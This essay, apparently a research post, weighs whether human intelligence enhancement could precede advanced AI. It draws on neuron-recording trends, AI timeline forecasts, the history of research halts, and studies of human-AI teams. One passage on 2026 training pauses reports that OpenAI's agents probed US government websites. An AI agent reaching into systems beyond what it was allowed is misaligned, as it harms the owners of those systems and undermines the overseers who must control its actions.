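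The first obstacle is getting gene editors into cells. The usual carrier is a small virus, AAV, which holds about 4,700 letters of DNA, barely enough for many editors. After one dose, the immune system usually blocks a second, so doctors could not easily make hundreds of changes in batches. The other obstacle is that treatment may come too late. For example, severe iodine deficiency before birth lowers intelligence, and giving iodine to the affected adults does not restore it.

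Benson-Tilsen also describes treating adults with signalling molecules that might restore their childhood capacity to learn, though he says he hasn't looked into this enough to know whether it makes sense. Another method he describes, transplanting more than 100 million lab-grown neurons, would need complex surgery and better neurons than anyone can yet grow.

He gives a general reason to doubt simple improvements, which he calls "Algernon's law". If a small change to the brain would have made people cleverer without any drawback, evolution would probably have made it already. The argument has exceptions. For instance, a brain that used more energy was a serious handicap when food was scarce, but would hardly matter now.

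### Implants and the count of neurons

A high-bandwidth implant could avoid genetics. Benson-Tilsen doubts that connecting a brain to a computer would help much with hard thinking, because nobody knows how to write software that does something useful with the signals of thought. He would rather connect distant parts of one brain, or two people's brains. Long-range connections make up about half the volume of a human brain but only about a tenth of a rodent's, which suggests to him that they matter for intelligence.

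He estimates that current implants provide fewer than 10,000 connections and that a large effect would probably require more than a million. Today's electrodes also kill more neurons than they record, which would be unacceptable at that scale. Connecting two people's brains might need only about a hundredth as many connections, but he is unsure how much this would improve their ability to solve philosophical problems.

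The closest thing to a trend for this technology is the growth in the number of neurons scientists can record at once. In 2011, Ian Stevenson and Konrad Kording surveyed 56 studies from five decades and found that the number had doubled every 7.4 years. They calculated that recordings would reach about 1,000 neurons within 15 years. *Revisiting the Moore's law of Neuroscience, 15 years later* (Musacchio, 2026) reports that this forecast has largely held and that recordings of hundreds to thousands of neurons are now routine.

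The growth may have sped up. xcorr's *accelerating progress in brain recording tech* (2021) fitted newer data for electrodes and got a doubling time of 4.5 years. A curve that allows for acceleration gave 3.6 years at its end. The estimate depends heavily on the statistical method, because these fits give more weight to the largest recordings. Stevenson repeated the analysis with slightly different models and got 4.5 to 5.6 years, though his page, Stevenson Lab's *Tracking Advances in Neural Recording*, still gives about seven.

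Going from 10,000 connections to a million takes 6.6 doublings, which is 49 years at the original rate and 24 at the fastest electrode rate. Even these estimates assume that implants for people improve as fast as laboratory recordings, which are mostly from animals. Cameras and lasers can record many more neurons, and xcorr estimates that the number recorded this way doubles in a little under two years. *Physical principles for scalable neural recording* reports that by 2013 microscopes could follow about 100,000 neurons in a young zebrafish, compared with about 250 for electrodes. But these optical methods are harder to use in people, because a human brain scatters light and sits inside a skull, while a young zebrafish is transparent.

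Recording more neurons has not brought a proportional gain in understanding either. According to Musacchio, Stevenson and Kording tested how well they could predict one neuron's firing from the others. Accuracy improved with the logarithm of the number recorded, so each doubling added about the same small amount. They expected the gains to stop once a recording included most of the relevant neurons. Models that treated each neuron separately didn't improve at all.

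| Quantity | Doubling time | Input or result |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons recorded by electrodes | 3.6 to 7.4 years | Input |
| Neurons recorded optically | Just under 2 years | Input |
| People in the largest study of schooling, 2013–2022 | About 2 years | Input |
| Training compute of the largest language models | About 5 months | Input |
| AI's 50% time horizon, since 2024 | About 4 months | Result |

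The table has no result for human enhancement because no yearly record of it exists. The nearest substitute is the share of variance that genetic scores explain, which could double only once or twice more even if it reached the 40% upper limit estimated from twin studies.

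## Under what conditions would enhancement come first?

Enhancement can come first only if very capable AI takes decades to arrive, or if someone finds a way to enhance adults. A child conceived in 2026 with the best commercially available embryo selection won't be a researcher before the late 2040s, and strong enhancement needs methods that nobody has yet. Some writers think enhancement deserves funding even if it will probably come second, and others expect people and machines to advance together.

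### The case for each order

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argued in a 2025 book that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person, would kill everyone. They support enhancement, but *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?* answers "No." It compares enhanced people to a cyborg horse built with the technology of 1908, the year of the first Ford Model T. They argue that a cyborg horse could in principle keep up with a racing car, but nobody would have built one that did before the car, even with a 20-year head start.

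Tsvi Benson-Tilsen accepts much of this. In an *FAQ* (2026) on whether AI is coming too soon for genetic methods to help, he concedes that these methods are "almost totally useless" if artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives within 15 years. By AGI he means a machine that can think through new problems and improve itself, and he doubts that one exists yet. He thinks nobody should be more than 80% confident that AGI will arrive that soon. In his view, today's models got most of their ability by copying what people had worked out and written down, so their rapid gains are weak evidence that they can originate ideas. He also expects AI to help little with the most important research, because coding isn't what holds that research back.

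The evidence is mixed. METR found that AI had sped up Anthropic's progress, which counts against his account, but models did poorly when METR asked them to design new tests, which fits it well.

He also argues that a pause in AI development needs a way to end safely. If today's researchers can't work out how to make AI safe, a pause only postpones the problem, unless someone uses the time to produce people who can. If only enhanced people can solve it, getting them a year earlier is worth as much as extending the pause by a year.

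In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, Yudkowsky and Soares also put enhancement before AI. They hope for people a step or two beyond Albert Einstein or the mathematician John von Neumann, who could tell that a clever-sounding idea was wrong before testing it. They think today's AI researchers can't do this, just as alchemists couldn't. They say that enhancement "is not a plan that can run alongside AI development", because even enhanced researchers would need years or decades to make AI safe. A cohort that started work in 2055 might therefore not finish until 2065 or later.

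The physicist Stephen Hsu rejected the choice between human enhancement and AI in Nautilus' *Don't Worry, Smart Machines Will Take Us With Them* (2015). He expected a feedback loop in which better minds invent better machine learning, which finds the genetic variants behind intelligence, which leads to better minds. He thought even a small number of enhanced people could matter, because a few exceptional people, such as Alan Turing and von Neumann, led the computer revolution. He expected that people would have begun engineering embryos for intelligence by 2050, and that enhanced people would drive change for the next century before machines perhaps surpassed them.

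Only the machine half of Hsu's loop has happened so far. Machine learning has advanced enormously since 2015, but not because anyone made people smarter. Hsu also expected genetic prediction to suddenly become much more effective at about a million genomes. In 2018, his team predicted about 40% of the variance in height using data from nearly half a million people. The studies of schooling passed a million people that same year, but their accuracy kept rising at about the same slow rate. This isn't a decisive test of his expectation, because those studies measured schooling rather than intelligence.

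### Two uncertain dates

The race can be written as a calculation with two dates. Let A be the year AI reaches a stated level and E the year an enhanced cohort is at work. If the dates are independent:

chance that enhancement comes first = sum over all years t of P(E = t) × P(A > t)

For each year, this multiplies the chance that enhancement arrives then by the chance that AI still hasn't. We first assume that E is certain to be 2055, which favours enhancement because it is 12 years earlier than the step-by-step timeline gave. The answer is then the chance that AI arrives after 2055.

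Published forecasts of A use different milestones. The AI Futures Project, a non-profit, forecasts the "automated coder", the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026) gave median dates of mid-2028 from Daniel Kokotajlo and mid-2030 from Eli Lifland.

Users of Metaculus, a public forecasting site, predict when a single general AI system will be able to pass a long Turing test and assemble a model car. The questioners in the Turing test try to expose the system as a machine, and assembling the car requires some robotics. In July 2026 the median forecast was October 2032.

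Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) has the hardest target, which requires AI to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The experts gave this an 80% chance of happening before 2100, with a median year of 2050 if it does.

A median alone doesn't give the chance of a much later date, so the table uses two assumptions, with waits counted from mid-2026. The first is that AI has the same chance of arriving every year. The second makes long delays more likely. It uses Lindy's formula with the median wait, m, in place of age, so the chance that AI takes longer than x years is m/(m + x).

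| Forecast | Median | Chance AI comes after 2055, constant yearly chance | Chance AI comes after 2055, long delays likelier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, automated coder | mid-2028 | under 0.01% | 7% |
| Lifland, automated coder | mid-2030 | 0.7% | 12% |
| Metaculus, general AI | October 2032 | 4% | 18% |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | 2050, if before 2100 | about 55% | about 55% |

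The last row comes more directly from the experts' answers. Half of 80% is 40%, so they leave a 60% chance that AI hasn't arrived by 2050. That falls to about 55% by 2055 if the chance of arrival is spread fairly evenly over the following decades. On this forecast, enhancement is slightly more likely than not to come first, while the other forecasts make that unlikely. Much of the difference arises because the forecasts are for different AI milestones. An automated coder might still be unable to solve the philosophical problems that Benson-Tilsen worries about, and a machine that beat 90% of professionals in almost every occupation might fall short of the best scientists.

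The probability that forecasters give to very long delays matters almost as much as their medians. Brendan Halstead, a third forecaster in the AI Futures group, later gave a 60% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and an 80% chance by January 2035. The chance that it hasn't arrived therefore halves in those five years, from 40% to 20%. If that chance kept halving every five years, it would be about 1% by 2055. If it fell more and more slowly, as in the table's last column, it would be about 8%.

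Uncertainty about E improves enhancement's odds of coming first. Suppose enhancement is equally likely to arrive in 2040, 2055 or 2070, and AI has the same chance of arriving each year, with the Metaculus median. Enhancement would come first 9% of the time, up from 4% when E is fixed. About four-fifths of that 9% comes from the 2040 date, so the methods that might work early matter most to enhancement's chances, even if they are unlikely to work that soon.

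Benson-Tilsen uses similar arithmetic to argue for speeding up enhancement. Suppose enhanced people would make the world safe in 50 years, and extra money brings that forward to 40. The benefit is the chance that AGI would have arrived between those dates. If AGI has a 5% chance of arriving each year, the benefit is:

0.95⁴⁰ − 0.95⁵⁰ = 0.05

That is five percentage points less risk of extinction, on his assumption that AGI arriving first would be fatal. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving each year, the benefit is still about one point. He calls that rate "extremely aggressive", but it implies a median wait of between six and seven years, about the same as the Metaculus forecast. With Lifland's median, the benefit is less than a tenth of a point.

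These forecasts also change quickly. Both medians moved about a year and a half closer in three months, from January 2026 estimates of late 2029 for Kokotajlo and early 2032 for Lifland. One reason was that Kokotajlo, impressed by Claude Opus 4.6, cut the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need at 80% success from three years to one. If time horizons double every four months, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months. In a reply published by the AI Futures Project, Lifland said he thought the biggest remaining difference between him and Kokotajlo, apart from the model's settings, was "a pure vibes-level difference".

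Later in 2026 the group moved its dates slightly earlier again. It also said that its forecasts would from then on assume AI develops as fast as is technically possible, so they exclude the possibility that governments or companies slow it down.

### How long would a halt have to last?

In July 2026 the same group, the AI Futures Project, published *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group calls the scenario a recommendation, not a prediction. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the researchers think that people can't prevent superintelligence but can slow it down until the world is ready. Even if everything went to plan, superintelligence would arrive when a child born in 2030 was ten, 15 years before the assumed cohort started work.

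The delay would have to last 25 years instead of ten to reach 2055. Lifland estimates, with wide uncertainty, a 35% to 40% risk that such a deal dissolves or becomes largely ineffective within five years. If the risk stayed the same in each later five-year period, the deal would have about a 10% chance of lasting 25 years. A deal that survived its first decade might be more likely to last, but better chips and algorithms could also allow a smaller secret project to break it.

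The pauses of 2026 were far shorter. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused part of its training for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August (*Path to Astra*, 2026). Anthropic said at the end of August that it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. In September the Associated Press reported that OpenAI had stopped training its latest models after its agents probed US government websites. OpenAI said it would resume once it was confident in new safeguards. Each company acted alone and mostly to fix its own security, so these pauses are weak evidence of what governments could enforce.

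Other fields have had longer halts:

| Halt | Length | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| Some gene-splicing experiments, 1974–75 | About 7 months | Scientists agreed on safety rules |
| Making bird flu spread between mammals, 2012–13 | 1 year (planned for 60 days) | Researchers resumed |
| US, British and Soviet nuclear tests, 1958–61 | Nearly 3 years | The Soviet Union resumed testing |
| US funding for some risky virus experiments, 2014–17 | 3 years | The government set up a review process |
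| Cloning people, since 1997 | 29 years so far | No verified case yet |

Only the ban on cloning would have been long enough for enhancement to come first. People also had the least to gain by breaking that ban, since a cloned child gives no country or company an advantage over its rivals. The halt in nuclear testing is the closer precedent for a deal between the United States and China, and it lasted less than three years.

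Public calls for restraint have grown stronger. In late 2025 tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for the industry to slow down, though not stop, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Later that month President Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", the Associated Press and CBS News reported.

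The harm from a long halt would also grow every year. Bostrom, replying to Yudkowsky and Soares, writes that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies", because people now alive will die of age or illness unless something changes. About 60 million people die each year, or 1.5 billion over 25 years. Superintelligence might save few of them, or kill everyone else as well, so the figure doesn't show whether a halt would be worthwhile. But old or ill people who believe that AI could cure them would have a strong reason to oppose a halt.

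Enhanced people might not use the extra time as Yudkowsky and Soares hope. In a discussion of the scenario with readers, an AI Futures Project author worried that enhanced people might race to build superintelligence, and get there sooner because they are cleverer. A reader replied that most enhanced people would probably want to stop anyone who tried. The author answered that many people at OpenAI and Anthropic already have very high IQs. Benson-Tilsen thinks enhancement would probably reduce the risk from AI, but says in *New cause area* (2026) that he isn't sure.

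### A stall, or a method for adults

AI could also stop improving without any agreement. In one of the three trajectories in the UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030*, progress has slowed by 2030 and AI outperforms people at only a minority of cognitive tasks. For enhancement to come first, that slowdown would have to last until 2055.

The technology records that Jeffrey Heninger collected contain one plateau for every 26 years of progress, which implies about a 14% chance that a stall begins in the next four years. The plateaus lasted 21 years on average. If they end at a constant rate, about 30% last 25 years or more. Together, these figures give a rough estimate of 4% for the chance of a stall that starts by 2030 and lasts until at least 2055. Biases in his sample could make this estimate too high or too low. AI has had two well-known slumps, in the 1970s and around 1990, and neither lasted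 much longer than a decade.

A method that worked on adults would change the odds more than a stall in AI progress would. If such a method produced enhanced researchers in 2035, and AI had a constant yearly chance of arriving, the probability that they would be at work before AI arrived is 39% using the Metaculus median for AI's arrival, 23% using Lifland's, and 5% using Kokotajlo's.

Benson-Tilsen says he would work on adult methods himself if he thought they could deliver strong enhancement sooner than a couple of decades from now. In the *FAQ* he gives several reasons for doubting it:

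- Billions of people already carry different genomes, so researchers can look up which variants go with high ability. No comparable data exist for changes to an adult brain, and someone who tried one might wait a year for a single data point.
- An adult whose brain had improved might need months or years to develop new ways of thinking, so an early test could miss a real effect.
- Scientists can check in animals whether a treatment is safe, but not whether it would make a person better at mathematics or philosophy.
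- Few patients need such treatments, so companies have little reason to pay for many experiments at once.

These delays add up because each experiment depends on the last. A method that needed ten two-year rounds of experiments would take 20 years to develop, however many laboratories worked on it. More money would let researchers test several versions in each round, which might reduce the number of rounds. Benson-Tilsen says he would probably join an effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project and would have some hope that it would succeed.

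Other people close to the field have become more cautious. In a comment on the AI Futures Project's scenario, a co-author of a widely read 2023 proposal to edit genes in adult brains called the proposal "very overly optimistic" and said it needs big breakthroughs in editing and delivery. In the same discussion, one of the scenario's authors doubted that brain implants would add three or four standard deviations, and said he would probably have written a different scenario if he thought they would.

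### Would AI bring enhancement sooner?

AI might supply the missing breakthroughs. On the timeline worked out earlier, making the laboratory steps ten times faster would bring the first enhanced researchers forward from 2067 to 2058. But a general AI that could do biology ten times faster than people would probably already exceed the level that enhancement was supposed to reach first, so AI would still come first.

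Narrow AI tools can speed up biology without being able to do much else. DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts a protein's shape in minutes, which used to take months or years of laboratory work, but it can't design its own successor. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest in *Why would making humans smarter help?* that AI carefully aimed at biotechnology might speed up enhancement. So AI could help enhancement come first if governments halted general AI but allowed narrow tools, which would require them to tell the two apart.

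AI tools can save time in designing a drug, but testing it in people still takes years. Insilico Medicine used AI to find a target for a lung disease and design a molecule against it, and had a candidate drug in about 18 months, by early 2021. Its trial in 71 patients was published in 2025. By then, human testing had taken more than twice as long as the design work, and larger trials were still to come. A treatment meant to raise intelligence would take as long to test, and longer if researchers had to follow treated people's development over several years.

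Some people would accept AI coming first. A reader of *New cause area* proposed making AI safe and then using it to develop enhancement faster than people could. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes how very rapid AI progress could bring medical advances that greatly lengthen healthy life, and methods for enhancing adults could plausibly come the same way. This would suit someone who wants to be smarter, but it would not help Yudkowsky and Soares, who want smarter people in order to make AI safe.

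Enhancement research could also help AI advance. In a footnote to *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?*, Yudkowsky and Soares worry that if scientists began to decode how the brain stores thoughts and experience, AI researchers might use the partial results before biologists could finish the work.

### Do people with AI stay ahead of AI?

If people merged with AI, the race would end, because every improvement in AI would also improve people. Kurzweil expects tiny devices in the bloodstream to connect the brain to computers during the 2030s. Elon Musk has said that Neuralink's long-term aim is a "symbiosis" with AI. He argues that phones and computers already extend people's minds and that the main limit is the slow connection, since typing with thumbs conveys very little of what a person is thinking.

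Yudkowsky and Soares reply that people can already get information into the brain quickly by looking at a screen. Besides delivering data, an implant would have to fit new knowledge into a person's existing beliefs and skills, and nobody knows how the brain stores those. They also ask what people would gain from a working implant when an AI could do the same things ten thousand times faster while controlling a million computers. The finding that people act at only about 10 bits per second, whatever the task, supports their doubts about output.

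The argument for merging also assumes that the human keeps contributing. Researchers can test this without surgery by comparing people who use AI with the AI alone. Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled 106 such experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024). On average, people with AI did better than people without it by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the two working alone by 0.23 standard deviations.

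The result depended on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people outperformed the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI outperformed people, adding a person made the result worse by 0.54 standard deviations, presumably because people overruled the AI when it was right. The experiments date from 2020 to 2023, and most were decision tasks, such as judging whether a review is fake. Teams did better at creating things, such as text or images, but only about a tenth of the results came from such tasks.

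Newer experiments with language models show the same problem. Ethan Goh and colleagues (2024) gave 50 doctors difficult cases to diagnose. Doctors who could use GPT-4 scored 76% and those who couldn't scored 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Andrew Bean and colleagues (2026) had about 1,300 members of the British public try to work out what might be wrong with an imaginary patient. The models alone named a relevant condition in 95% of cases, but people using the same models did so in fewer than 35%, no better than people using their usual methods, such as a search engine. Many participants using the models left out important details or ignored a correct suggestion. Better training and software could probably close some of this gap, but only up to the level the AI reaches alone.

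Chess has the longest record of people working with machines. In 1998, a year after IBM's Deep Blue beat him, the world champion Garry Kasparov played a match against Veselin Topalov in which both could consult a computer. It ended 3–3, although Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers a month before. In 2005 two American amateurs with three ordinary computers won an online tournament open to any mixture of people and machines, beating grandmasters who also had computers. The amateurs were skilled at deciding which program to trust in each position. Kasparov concluded that a good way of working with machines could matter more than strength at chess.

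That advantage shrank as the programs improved. By the late 2010s, a person who overruled the best program was usually wrong. People still compete in correspondence chess, which allows computers and gives players days for each move, but nearly every top-level game now ends in a draw. Teams of people and programs therefore kept an edge for perhaps 10 to 20 years after programs overtook the best unaided players.

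Research is much less tidy than chess, and people still choose the questions and judge the answers better than AI does, so scientists who use AI may stay ahead of AI working alone for longer than chess teams did. But if AI passed the best unaided scientists in the early 2030s and human-AI teams then stayed ahead for only as long as they did in chess, their lead would end between the early 2040s and the early 2050s, before the assumed cohort started work.
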